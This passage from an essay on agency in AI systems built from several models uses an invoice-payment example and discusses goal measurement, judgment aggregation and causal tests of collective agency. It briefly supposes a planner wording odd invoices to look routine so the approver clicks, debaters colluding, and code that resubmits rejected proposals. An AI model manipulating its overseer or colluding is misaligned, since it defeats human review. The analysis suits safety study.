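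So no single component needs to be much of an agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a different degree: representing its surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. The payment tool has almost none of them, although it is the only component that moves money. Chai and Railton's driverless taxi is a simpler example of dividing these capacities, since the passenger supplies the destination and the car does the rest. They add that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency.

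When an agent is made of separate parts, a failure can come from a part other than its goal. The AI agent that accepted the $45,000 invoice was following a procedure document that nobody had updated. The fault lay mainly in its situational awareness, so a better goal would have helped little. A planner with a sound goal and accurate records can still achieve nothing if the scaffold drops its proposals.

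The ingredients may be hard to separate fully in practice. A company that buys a model for its planning ability also gets whatever tendencies the developer trained into it, and some of these may work like goals.

### Where a goal can be

A goal can enter the payments system in at least four places. One is the model's training. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and may also train them to keep answers short and finish quickly. A tendency to finish quickly could conflict with checking every delivery record.

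The prompt contains a second goal, the director's policy of paying the agreed price for goods that have arrived. The scaffold can contain another that nobody wrote down as a goal. If its code resubmits rejected proposals until they pass, it pushes the system towards payment regardless of the prompt. The people who run the system also have goals. The director wants suppliers to keep delivering and wants to lose nothing to fraud, and the written policy only partly covers these aims.

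Chai and Railton observe that today's AI agents mostly get their goals from the humans who operate them. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that philosophers and AI researchers at a Montreal symposium in May 2026 generally agreed that the goals come from outside the agent. But they can come from the model's developer, whoever wrote the prompt and the programmers of the scaffold, who may never have met and may want different things.

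One speaker, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, argued that an agent in the philosophical sense pursues its own ends, which would exclude systems with assigned goals. Another, Jeff Sebo, warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whose biology and upbringing also shape what they want. Sebo seems right on this point, because where a goal came from doesn't determine whether a system now pursues it.

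### A replacement test

A practical way to find where a goal lies is to change one component at a time, leave the others responding as they did before, and see whether the system pursues something different. The nearest precedent is a procedure in *Discovering Agents* for working out which variables in a system affect which others. The experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of the two, and checks whether the other responds.

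The test needs cases in which the candidate goals would lead to different actions. For the payments system, these could be invoices without proof of delivery. A system whose goal is to make only valid payments should pay none of them, while one whose goal is to empty the queue should pay them all.

Suppose the company runs 40 such invoices through a safe copy of the system. Each time a doubtful proposal goes to the reviewers, it has a 20% chance of getting two votes, and the scaffold resubmits a rejected proposal up to five times. Its chance of passing at least once in six attempts is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, so about 30 of the 40 reach the approver, who approves whatever she sees.

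| Change | Expected payments out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| A different planner that writes similar proposals | 30 |
| Stricter prompts for the reviewers, so that a proposal has a 5% chance each time | 11 |
| An approver who lets through 60% of bad proposals | 18 |
| No resubmission | 8 |

Three of the changes reduce the number of bad payments, but only removing the resubmission code ends the push past refusals. With stricter prompts, the reviewers refuse more often, yet resubmission still raises a bad invoice's chance of passing from 5% to 26%. The more careful approver also faces repeated resubmissions. The goal of clearing the queue, if we call it that, was in a few lines of ordinary code, and an inspector who interviewed each model about its aims would have missed it.

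That code isn't an agent by the causal criterion, because it would keep resubmitting even if every payment went to a closed account. Its programmers presumably wanted fewer stuck invoices, and they would have written something else if they had foreseen the result, so the code is in the same position as the thermostat.

The test can miss a goal that has two sources. If both the model's training and its prompt favour paying quickly, changing only one may make no difference. Changing both together avoids this problem. Replacing a model also changes how capable the system is, and a system that has become worse at reaching a goal can look like one that has dropped it.

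### Measurements of goal-directedness

Everitt and colleagues designed their measure to separate effort from ability. They compare a model's result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully, and with what random choices would achieve:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first assess how accurately the model estimates a single block's height when that is its only task, then simulate the towers it would build if it estimated every block that accurately. If towers from random pairs averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and the model's own towers 16.5 cm, its score would be (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

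Most of the models scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take them. A prompt urging the model to "really go for it" helped Gemini 2.0 Flash but did not close the gap. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that some of the difference comes from training rather than from the prompt. The experiments tested models available in early 2025, which have long since been surpassed. They used no scaffolds and covered only goals stated in the prompt.

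In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to a goal square. It did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The model might go for the key because of its training, since keys in games are usually worth having, or because the prompt explained what keys do. Rewriting the prompt could help distinguish these explanations.

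The researchers also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This is better evidence that the model was pursuing the goal than success alone, because it connects what the model does with how it represents its surroundings.

### The same model in different scaffolds

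Few studies directly measure how a scaffold changes a system's goals, but there is good evidence about how it affects other behaviour. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, for 60,112 scored evaluations. Two of the scaffolds left the average safety score within two percentage points of the direct result. The third, which splits a task among several workers and merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

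The cause was that the scaffold usually left out the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so the workers were answering a different question from the one on the test. The average also hid large changes in opposite directions. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse in the task-splitting scaffold than when run directly, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better.

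The lost answer options are a simpler explanation for at least part of the change in Opus's scores than the scaffold giving it a stronger aim to please, which someone might infer from the scores alone. Overall, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. Gringras also cites an earlier study of 750 tasks for AI systems that act in physical settings, in which the system's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

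Scaffolds can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree across different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, but 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of using websites. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.004 to 0.577. These rankings measure success at the tasks, so a different ranking doesn't necessarily mean that a system's goal has changed.

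Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) claim in *Intentionality is a Design Decision* that persistent memory, deeper planning and freer use of tools make a system pursue goals in a more sustained way. They propose scoring systems from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, including purpose and persistence over time, but they have not yet tested the scheme. A reasonable first test would be to switch a planner's memory on and off while keeping everything else the same.

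### Specifying a goal

A prompt states what one model should aim at, but what the system pursues also depends on the model's training, the scaffold's rules and the people who can intervene. A director who wants no payment made without proof of delivery should therefore put that requirement in several places. The prompt can state it, the payment tool can block requests that lack a signed delivery record, and the scaffold should not resubmit a proposal that the reviewers rejected for lack of proof.

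The company also needs to repeat its tests when it replaces a component, since Gringras found that the same scaffold can change two models' behavior in opposite directions. The test invoices should include cases where the director's real aims differ from the written policy, such as a duplicate invoice that still matches the contract and the delivery record.

### Is goal talk only a convenience?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well an observer's model fits a system, and several models may fit equally well. For example, a mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Measurement gets harder when several agents respond to one another, because what each should do quickly becomes too complex to compute.

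They also tried to find goals inside neural networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to read goals directly from weights, but it is less of a problem for Arghal and colleagues, who examined a network's activity while it was working. But what they decoded was the location of the goal square, which is not quite the same as finding that the model was trying to get there.

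The objection holds for the resubmission code. Anyone who reads the code can predict that removing it will reduce bad payments from 30 to 8. Saying that the system "wanted" an empty queue adds nothing to that prediction, just as saying that a rock wants to roll downhill adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity. The planner is different because nobody can yet work out from a large model's weights what it will do when a supplier closes its account, but if we assume that it is trying to pay valid invoices, we get a definite prediction we can test. If such predictions keep succeeding when people change the circumstances, the attributed goal reflects something about how the system works, even if the observer chose the vocabulary.

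Rajcic and Søgaard's point about competing descriptions still holds. The company's payment records may fit "pay for goods that arrived" and "pay whatever two reviewers accept" equally well until it receives an invoice that should be paid under one description but not the other. If the 400 crates never arrived, their invoice was such a case, and the system's decision to pay it fits only the second description.

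## When a group counts as an agent

If the company pays whatever two reviewers accept, it can pay for goods that never arrived, even though nobody in the company wants that. Philosophers who study groups ask when a judgment or goal belongs to the group itself and not just to some of its members. A group agent is a group that itself meets the conditions for being an agent.

The best-known theory of group agents comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit. List explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that any agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on its surroundings based on both. A firm, a court or a church can meet these conditions, but the pedestrians on a street can't as a group. Workers on strike remain separate agents even though they act together.

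The theory also requires a degree of rationality. *Redundant Group Agency* (Moen, 2019) identifies three standards of rationality in the theory: an agent's beliefs should fit the facts, its attitudes should fit one another, and it should be able to act on them. For a group, being able to act means having members who act on its behalf.

Acting together once is not enough to make a group an agent. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. Nothing about how they are organised determines what they would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A club or a corporation, by contrast, has procedures for working out what to do in new circumstances, which Pettit describes as "a plan, as it were, for making plans".

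Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation is an agent because it has what he called an internal decision structure. This structure consists of a chart showing who holds each post and who answers to whom, and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the corporation's own. In the payments system, the chart runs from the planner through the reviewers to the approver, and the recognition rule requires two approvals and the approver's recorded consent. If a programmer bypassed these steps and sent the company's money, the company would not have decided to send it. According to Fourie, French held that a corporation's agency is more than the sum of its members' agency. Pettit regards French's structure as broadly the same as the organisational structure in the theory he developed with List.

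French's structure identifies which decisions are the company's, but it doesn't ensure that they are consistent with one another. List and Pettit showed how hard this consistency is to achieve.

### One set of votes, two verdicts

Suppose the company should pay an invoice only if the supplier is on its approved list and the goods have arrived. The three reviewing models, A, B and C, answer both questions and then judge whether payment is due.

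| | Supplier approved? | Goods arrived? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | No | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each model's own answers are consistent. Two of the three models accept that the supplier is approved and two accept that the goods arrived, but two reject the payment that follows from those answers. The company pays if the scaffold counts the votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion itself, but not if it counts the votes on the conclusion.

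The pattern comes from law, where a court of three judges may have to decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and so whether the defendant is liable. Legal scholars call it the doctrinal paradox, and *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) traces a similar example to 1921. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses the broader name "discursive dilemma" because any group that reasons about connected questions can face it.

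With these votes, the aggregation rule settles the case, because changing only the rule and keeping all nine answers the same changes the outcome. Yet the rule is no more an agent than the resubmission code was. The models' answers matter too. When the scaffold counts premises, the payment requires B's "yes" on the supplier and C's "yes" on the delivery, so B and C are among the components that settled a payment they both voted against.

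Combining numbers can cause the same problem. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) shows that taking the median or average of each quantity separately can violate a constraint that every expert respects. Suppose one reviewer reads the documents as 400 crates at $30 each, for a total of $12,000, another as 400 crates at $20, or $8,000, and a third as 200 crates at $30, or $6,000. The medians are 400 crates, $30 a crate and a total of $8,000, but 400 crates at $30 would cost $12,000.

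*Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes a version of this problem in a panel of four AI judges. The judges rated submissions using methods from wargaming, giving each a difficulty and a modifier, which together imply a chance of success. At first the panel took the median of each number separately, which could produce a pair that no judge had given. In one ruling, two judges seemed to disagree strongly because one gave a difficulty of 17 and the other 11, but their modifiers differed too, and both pairs implied a 65% chance. The builders switched to the median of the implied chances. The two rules gave different difficulties in 307 of 378 rulings, differing by about two points on average and by as much as seven.

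### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that, within certain limits, no rule avoids the dilemma. They consider a group of two or more members who judge at least two independent propositions, here "the supplier is approved" (P) and "the goods arrived" (Q), along with "P and Q" and its negation. Each member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. In other words, the member accepts either a proposition or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the propositions already accepted. No aggregation rule can guarantee all this for the group's judgments while also meeting three conditions:

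- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of such judgments.
- **Anonymity.** No member's judgments have special weight, so the result stays the same if members swap their judgments.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The votes of A, B and C show why. Anonymity and systematicity imply that only the number of supporters matters. P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters (B and C support the last), so the rule must accept all three or none.

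If the group accepts all three propositions, it is committed to "P and Q", which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, it has not accepted the negation of "P and Q", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". But P follows from "P and Q", and the group has not accepted P.

The proof extends to larger groups. For any larger odd number of members, we can add members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, and the three counts stay equal. For an even number, List and Pettit construct votes in which exactly half the members accept "P and Q", so the rule has to accept both that proposition and its negation, or neither.

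This argument doesn't depend on majorities, so it also excludes two-thirds rules and even a rule of always following the minority. Giving up anonymity alone doesn't help much. List reports a later theorem by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showing that the only rules left are dictatorships, where one fixed member's judgments always become the group's.

### What each escape costs

A group can escape the theorem by giving up one of its requirements. The table applies four rules to the same votes.

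| Rule | Supplier approved? | Goods arrived? | Pay? | What the group gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on every question | Yes | Yes | No | Judgments that fit together |
| Majority on the premises only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Systematicity |
| Model B decides everything | Yes | No | No | Anonymity |
| All three must agree | No view | No view | No view | Completeness |

Keeping the contradiction is the least attractive option, because the group's judgments then support both paying and not paying.

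Counting only the votes on the premises gives a clear verdict, but the group may act against its members' conclusions. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority thinks the danger is serious, a majority thinks the device would work, and a majority thinks the loss of pay is bearable. Yet each worker doubts one of these claims, so the votes on the premises approve a plan that all three oppose. The same can happen with payments if the company adds a third condition, that the amount matches the contract. If each reviewer doubts a different condition, every condition passes two to one, and the company makes a payment that all three reviewers would reject.

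The members also have to agree on which questions are the premises. One member may start by asking whether the supplier is approved and whether the goods arrived. Another may be surer that the invoice as a whole looks fraudulent, and infer that either the supplier isn't approved or the goods didn't arrive.

Letting one member decide makes the group as consistent as that member, but makes the other votes pointless. A milder version lets someone decide only when the votes conflict. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025), a survey of systems built from several language models, finds that these systems commonly use dictatorial or popular voting. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares several kinds of vote, including one in which each AI agent divides 25 points among the answers. It also compares these votes with a protocol in which a separate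 judge reads all the answers and writes a new one. The judge may well avoid contradictions, but the agents that wrote the answers then only advise it.

Requiring unanimity often leaves the group with no view. A smaller supermajority can also guarantee consistency if it is more than (k − 1)/k of the members, where k is the number of propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject any given proposition that the group accepts, so at least one member accepts all of them. The group's views are consistent because that member's views are. With three propositions and three reviewers, all three must still agree. If they don't, the group may have no view, which is not a neutral result for the packaging firm because it goes unpaid.

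A group can also try to prevent the troublesome combinations of votes. Majority voting is safe for an odd number of members if we can line them up so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes is on one side of everyone who answers no. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle. A, B and C can't form such a line, because whoever is in the middle disagrees with both of the others on one question: A on payment, B on delivery and C on the supplier. If C also came to doubt the delivery, the order A, B, C would work, and the group would adopt B's judgments and refuse to pay.

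Discussion might lead the members to agree, but experiments with language models have had mixed results. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), discussion worked better than simply combining answers in four studies, whose tasks included forecasting and spotting hidden malicious behaviour by a stronger AI agent. The groups consisted of small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the improvement depended on mixing model families. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares voting and discussion in panels of three or seven models, and its results for weaker models are less encouraging.

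Discussion can also make a panel's judgments worse. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) used uncontroversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when it had all the facts. Several AI agents discussing the same cases misjudged 19.2% of them, which the study attributes to facts dropping out of the conversation. A panel can therefore become consistent by losing the evidence that divided it. If the reviewers stop mentioning the unsigned warehouse entry, they may well agree to pay.

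Models may also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that correlated errors leave a panel of nine models with far fewer than nine independent opinions. A company that uses three copies of one model will probably see fewer split votes, and so fewer discursive dilemmas, but it will also get less of the checking it wanted from a panel. Most of these experiments measure whether a panel gets individual answers right, so they provide little evidence about how often its answers to connected questions contradict one another.

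### From the theorem to a group agent

List and Pettit use the theorem to argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, reconstructs their argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. People often succeed in identifying a group's intentions, for example when they explain what a court or a company is trying to do.
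2. The group intentions they identify are rational, so they fit the group's other attitudes.
3. The rules that people normally rely on to derive a group's attitudes from its members' attitudes can't guarantee rational results.
4. It is possible to identify a group's intention even if no rule derives it from the members' attitudes.
5. So some group intentions do not follow from the members' attitudes by a rule, and the group's agency is not reducible to that of its members.

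The theorem alone doesn't establish the third premise, because counting only independent premises always gives consistent results. Flanagan argues that this method still isn't rational, because an agent who notices a contradiction has to reflect on which judgment to give up, and a rule that fixes the answer in advance leaves no room for reflection.

List and Pettit describe a procedure, the straw vote, that does leave room for it. The members vote, see that the results clash, and vote again on which judgment to revise. In the payments case, they could decide that the supplier isn't approved, that the goods didn't arrive, or that payment is due after all. If each model sticks to its own view, C will choose the first option, B the second and A the third, so this vote may end in a tie. Flanagan adds that courts don't take such votes, though people attribute intentions to courts all the time.

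Flanagan mainly disputes the fourth premise, which List and Pettit leave unstated. We can learn what a person intends by asking her, without knowing anything about her brain. A group, unlike a person, has no direct access to its own attitudes, so we can identify its intention only from its members' attitudes and a rule for combining them. If that is right, the theorem instead supports the conclusion that groups have intentions, but not always rational ones.

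Flanagan may underestimate what outsiders can learn. A supplier who receives a notice that payment is on its way knows what the company intends without knowing how anyone voted. For Pettit, a group is an agent partly because it has an authorised spokesperson or some other voice that its members agree to follow. Flanagan could reply that the notice expresses the company's intention only because some rule gives it that authority.

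In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit hold that a group's judgments do depend on its members' contributions, but that a rational group's judgment on one question can't generally depend only on the members' judgments on that question. When the scaffold counts votes on the premises, anyone who knows how A, B and C voted on the supplier and the delivery can work out that the company will pay, while someone who knows only that they voted two to one against payment will wrongly conclude that it won't.

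List has another argument that doesn't use the theorem. Economists explain what firms do by attributing goals and beliefs to them, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If these explanations are indispensable, we have a provisional reason to think that firms and states really are agents, just as we believe in gravity because we need it in physics.

### Objections to group agents

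Individualists deny that we need such explanations. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues that "the committee approved the invoice" describes several people who brought something about together, each with their own intentions. The chair can act for the committee because the others accept that her signature will count as the committee's decision. On this view, once we know the people, their roles and the rules they accept, we don't need a further agent called "the committee" to explain what happened.

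Moen argues that treating a group as an agent can mislead us, because members may vote strategically. Suppose B wants to stop the payment and the scaffold counts votes on each premise. B believes the supplier is approved, but saying so would help release the money. If B votes no on both questions, the supplier gets only A's vote and the company doesn't pay. The company's official position is then that the supplier isn't approved, although two of its three reviewers believe it is. We can explain this mistake by B's goal, but not by treating the company as a single mind that forms beliefs from evidence.

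Whether reviewing models would behave like this is an empirical question. Questioning them separately hides the other votes from B, but a second "no" can only help B, whatever those votes are. The company could ask each model about only one condition and not reveal what depends on the answer, but then no reviewer would look at the invoice as a whole.

The individualists' case is strong for anyone who can read the scaffold's code and the votes. The packaging firm can see neither, so it will probably do best to assume that the company wants to pay valid invoices and believes its own warehouse records. But this shows only that group-level explanations are useful to outsiders, whereas List claims that the group's agency is real.

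Both sides can agree that following a consistent rule is not enough to make something an agent. A sunflower turns reliably towards the sun, but Pettit denies that it is an agent because it can't adjust to more significant changes in its circumstances. Similarly, a panel could give perfectly coherent answers about suppliers and deliveries but have no way to respond when a supplier's bank account closes.

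A group agent also has to keep its judgments consistent over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that every group with declared purposes will face this problem, and has to solve it by making its own judgments rational as a group rather than relying on each member to be rational.

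In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins thinks that the standard accounts of agency leave out feeling. These accounts identify agents by how their attitudes function together, or by the intentional stance. Collins argues that complex machines already pass these tests, but that we can't properly blame a machine, since one purpose of blame is to make its target feel remorse. If some groups do deserve blame, they must have something like a capacity to feel, which they acquire from their members.

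Collins objects to the standard accounts only where blame is concerned, and accepts that they are probably good enough for other aspects of agency, such as acting and having duties. A panel of language models could therefore be an agent without deserving blame, assuming that the models feel nothing. List is more willing to hold artificial agents responsible.

### Which payment systems would qualify

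Most versions of the payments system don't meet List and Pettit's conditions. If the reviewers vote only on whether to pay, the panel can't contradict itself on a single invoice, but it has no view about the supplier or the goods. If B decides everything, the panel's attitudes are B's, and Moen points out that a group ruled by a dictator is not a separate agent. The same goes for a group that strictly follows its majority. Counting the votes on each premise comes closer to meeting the conditions, because the system can then hold a view that most of its reviewers reject, but the counting rule can't revise anything when circumstances change.

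A more promising design would return clashing votes to the reviewers, who would choose which judgment to revise. It would keep a record of earlier verdicts, so that if the panel accepted an unsigned warehouse entry as proof of delivery in March, it could not reject one in June without reconsidering the earlier decision. When a payment bounced, the planner would look for the supplier's new bank details. These practices would continue if the company replaced one of the models, much as a firm keeps its policies when employees leave.

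Such a system would represent its situation, pursue a goal, act through the payment tool and correct its own inconsistencies. An individualist could still insist that the planner and the reviewers do all of this, rather than the system. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) treats this question as testable and offers a framework for asking when several AI agents act as if they were one.

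### Members or equipment?

If the company is a group agent, its reviewing models could be members, like the accounts employee, or equipment, like the warehouse scales. The Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, included this among its open questions.

Having a vote can't be enough to make something a member, since a company could give the casting vote to a coin. Pettit requires members to go along intentionally with what the group asks of them. They don't have to do so willingly, so someone who takes a job only to avoid starving is still a member. But they must at least foresee that following their instructions will contribute to what the group does.

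Bees don't meet this requirement, because in Pettit's view they have no discretion over what they do. A hive can still be an agent, but it is more like an organism made of cells than like a company. By the same reasoning, models could make up an agent without being members of it the way employees are members of a firm.

A reviewing model is hard to classify. If its prompt includes the rule that two approvals release the money, the model can take this into account, for example by asking for a signed delivery record before it approves a large invoice. In this respect it is more like an employee than a bee. But Pettit connects human membership with people's view that they can be asked to justify their actions and be blamed for them. A model can produce a justification on request, but nobody in the accounts department would hold it to its answer as they would a colleague.

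On Pettit's account, then, current models are probably closer to equipment, even though they exercise judgment. They could more easily count as agents under List's three conditions, which don't depend on what an agent is made of. List even suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence.

Whether the reviewers count as equipment or as members affects which agent we should say paid the packaging firm. If they are equipment, the approver is the only member taking part in the run. One person using tools is not a group, so the agent is either the approver or the company as a whole. If the reviewers can be members, the company may contain a smaller group agent with no human members, which could keep judging invoices while the approver is away.

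## A causal test of whether several agents act as one

Whether the planner and the reviewing models form a group agent of their own depends partly on what they would do if circumstances changed, which the company could test. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond treat several agents as one if doing so successfully predicts their joint behaviour. The members don't need to share intentions or think about one another. The paper's main concern is safety, since several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has, without anyone intending it.

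### Policies and what they respond to

A causal model consists of variables and rules for how they depend on one another. It can be used to work out what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extended these models to situations with several decision-makers. In these causal games, some variables are decisions, and a decision has no rule until the player responsible for it chooses one.

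Each ordinary variable also has a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that sets its value. Whether the planner proposes to pay for the crates is an ordinary variable, and its mechanism is the planner's policy for proposing payments. Whether the money arrives is another ordinary variable, and its mechanism is the chance that a transfer to a given account goes through. If the packaging firm closes its account, that chance drops to zero. If the planner changes its policy as a result, it passes the test that Kenton and colleagues propose for individual agents.

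Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond define an agent relative to a utility function, which scores every possible outcome, and a standard of rationality. They mostly use best response, which requires an agent to pick a policy with the highest expected score, given everyone else's policies and how the world works. A component is an agent only if it meets the standard in every combination of circumstances in the model, including ones that never arise.

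This definition is easy to satisfy. If the payment tool's utility is 7 whatever happens, all policies are equally good, so anything it does is a best response. No observation could contradict this description, so it predicts nothing. A non-trivial agent must also behave differently, given the same inputs, in at least two sets of circumstances. This requirement excludes the tool, but not a component that changes its policy for no good reason, since a constant utility permits that too. Calling a component an agent is therefore informative only if the utility function rules out some behavior.

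### Predicting the whole

An abstraction replaces a detailed causal model with a simpler one. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example with 99 voters and two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each voter. The simpler one instead has only the winner and the vote totals for three groups of 33, whose members respond to advertising in the same way. To check the simpler model, someone can run the same advertisement in both models and add up the votes in the detailed one. The simpler model is valid if the results always match.

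This check covers only changes to the advertising. Changing the third voter's vote has no clear meaning in a model that contains only group totals.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond apply the idea to agents by replacing a detailed model that has several decision-makers with a simple model that has one. The simple model must predict what the group does when nobody interferes, and also what it does after any change to the parts or their surroundings that has a counterpart in the simple model. In what they call a strong abstraction, every change possible in the simple model also corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

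### The actor and the critic

Their main example is a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding good results. An actor chooses an action, and a critic predicts the reward each action will bring. The critic minimises its prediction error, while the actor maximises the critic's prediction for the action it takes.

Suppose the actor can go left or right and ends up in one of two rooms, one with a 90% chance of a reward and the other with a 10% chance. Going left leads to the better room 30% of the time, and going right leads there 80% of the time. The critic calculates the chance of a reward as 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 for left and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for right, so the actor goes right. If an experimenter swaps the rewards between the rooms, the critic's predictions change to 0.66 for left and 0.26 for right, and the actor goes left.

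Neither component maximises reward. After the swap, the actor would still go right if the critic's predictions stayed fixed. A higher reward does not in itself reduce the critic's error, because correct predictions of 0.26 and 0.74 have the same average squared error. Yet the pair always takes the action more likely to be rewarded. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond prove that a model with a single, reward-maximising agent is a strong abstraction of the two-part system.

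The proof resolves a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues attribute to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. One natural diagram of an actor-critic system, in which only the critic is an agent, implies that the system is not trying to influence the reward, although in any practical sense it is. Kenton and colleagues had already drawn the single-agent version as an alternative but not shown why it was legitimate.

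The formal model assumes the critic predicts correctly for both actions. A real critic may learn only from the actions the actor takes, so nothing would correct a mistaken prediction about an action the actor never tries. The pair could then settle on the worse action.

An inspector who examined each component's goal separately would find that one follows advice and the other forecasts accurately, but would miss what they do together. The payments system could develop the same structure if the company added a model that predicts whether the approver will click "approve" and had the planner choose the wording with the highest predicted chance of approval. Together they would work to get her approval, for instance by making odd invoices look routine, although neither has the goal of influencing her.

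Kenton and colleagues describe a similar risk in systems that recommend online content. Other researchers had suggested scoring a recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than on real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to manipulate the user's opinions. But if developers build that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model's predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to its own influence on users.

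### A shared goal may not be enough

Components can also share a goal without acting as one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both score 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and 0 if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. But if both agents are choosing 0, neither can do better by switching alone, so under best response they may stay there. The single-agent model fails because it predicts only one of the two possible outcomes.

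If each agent instead assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, both would choose 1 and the single-agent model would work. Whether they count as one agent therefore depends on how they reason as well as what they want. This could matter for systems built from copies of one model, because each copy might expect the others to reason as it does.

### Ruling out a group agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond also prove, in Proposition 16, that a group is not a non-trivial agent in the simple model if three conditions hold: (1) the group's parts have fixed policies, which never adapt to one another or to their surroundings; (2) the simple model keeps all the information about the group's inputs; and (3) the simple model is a strong abstraction.

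A non-trivial agent has to treat the same input differently in different circumstances, but a group can't do this if each of its parts always treats that input in the same way.

The condition about inputs is needed because a careless summary of them can make a fixed policy look adaptive. Suppose the reviewers approve every invoice with a signed delivery record and reject the rest, but the simple model's input includes only whether a record exists. If the warehouse goes from signing 60% of its records to signing 90%, the approval rate for invoices with a record also rises from 60% to 90%, and the reviewers seem to have become more lenient even though they are applying the same rule.

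Whether the proposition applies to language models depends on what we count as a policy. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, and so does the rule that maps its input text to its output. If we count that rule as the policy, a notice about a closed account is just another input, and a panel of such models has fixed policies. But if a model's policy is what it does with a given supplier's invoices, the notice changes the policy and the proposition doesn't apply.

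An appendix on language models suggests using such results to check AI debate, a safety method in which models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate depends on the models being real opponents and could fail if they effectively colluded toward another goal. But if developers train the debaters against each other, each one's policy adapts to the other's, so Proposition 16 can't rule out a group agent.

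### Five simulated countries

To try the approach on larger groups, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffer from the world total. The researchers reduced the citizens' preference for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and checked whether a model that treated each country as a single agent could predict the new pollution levels.

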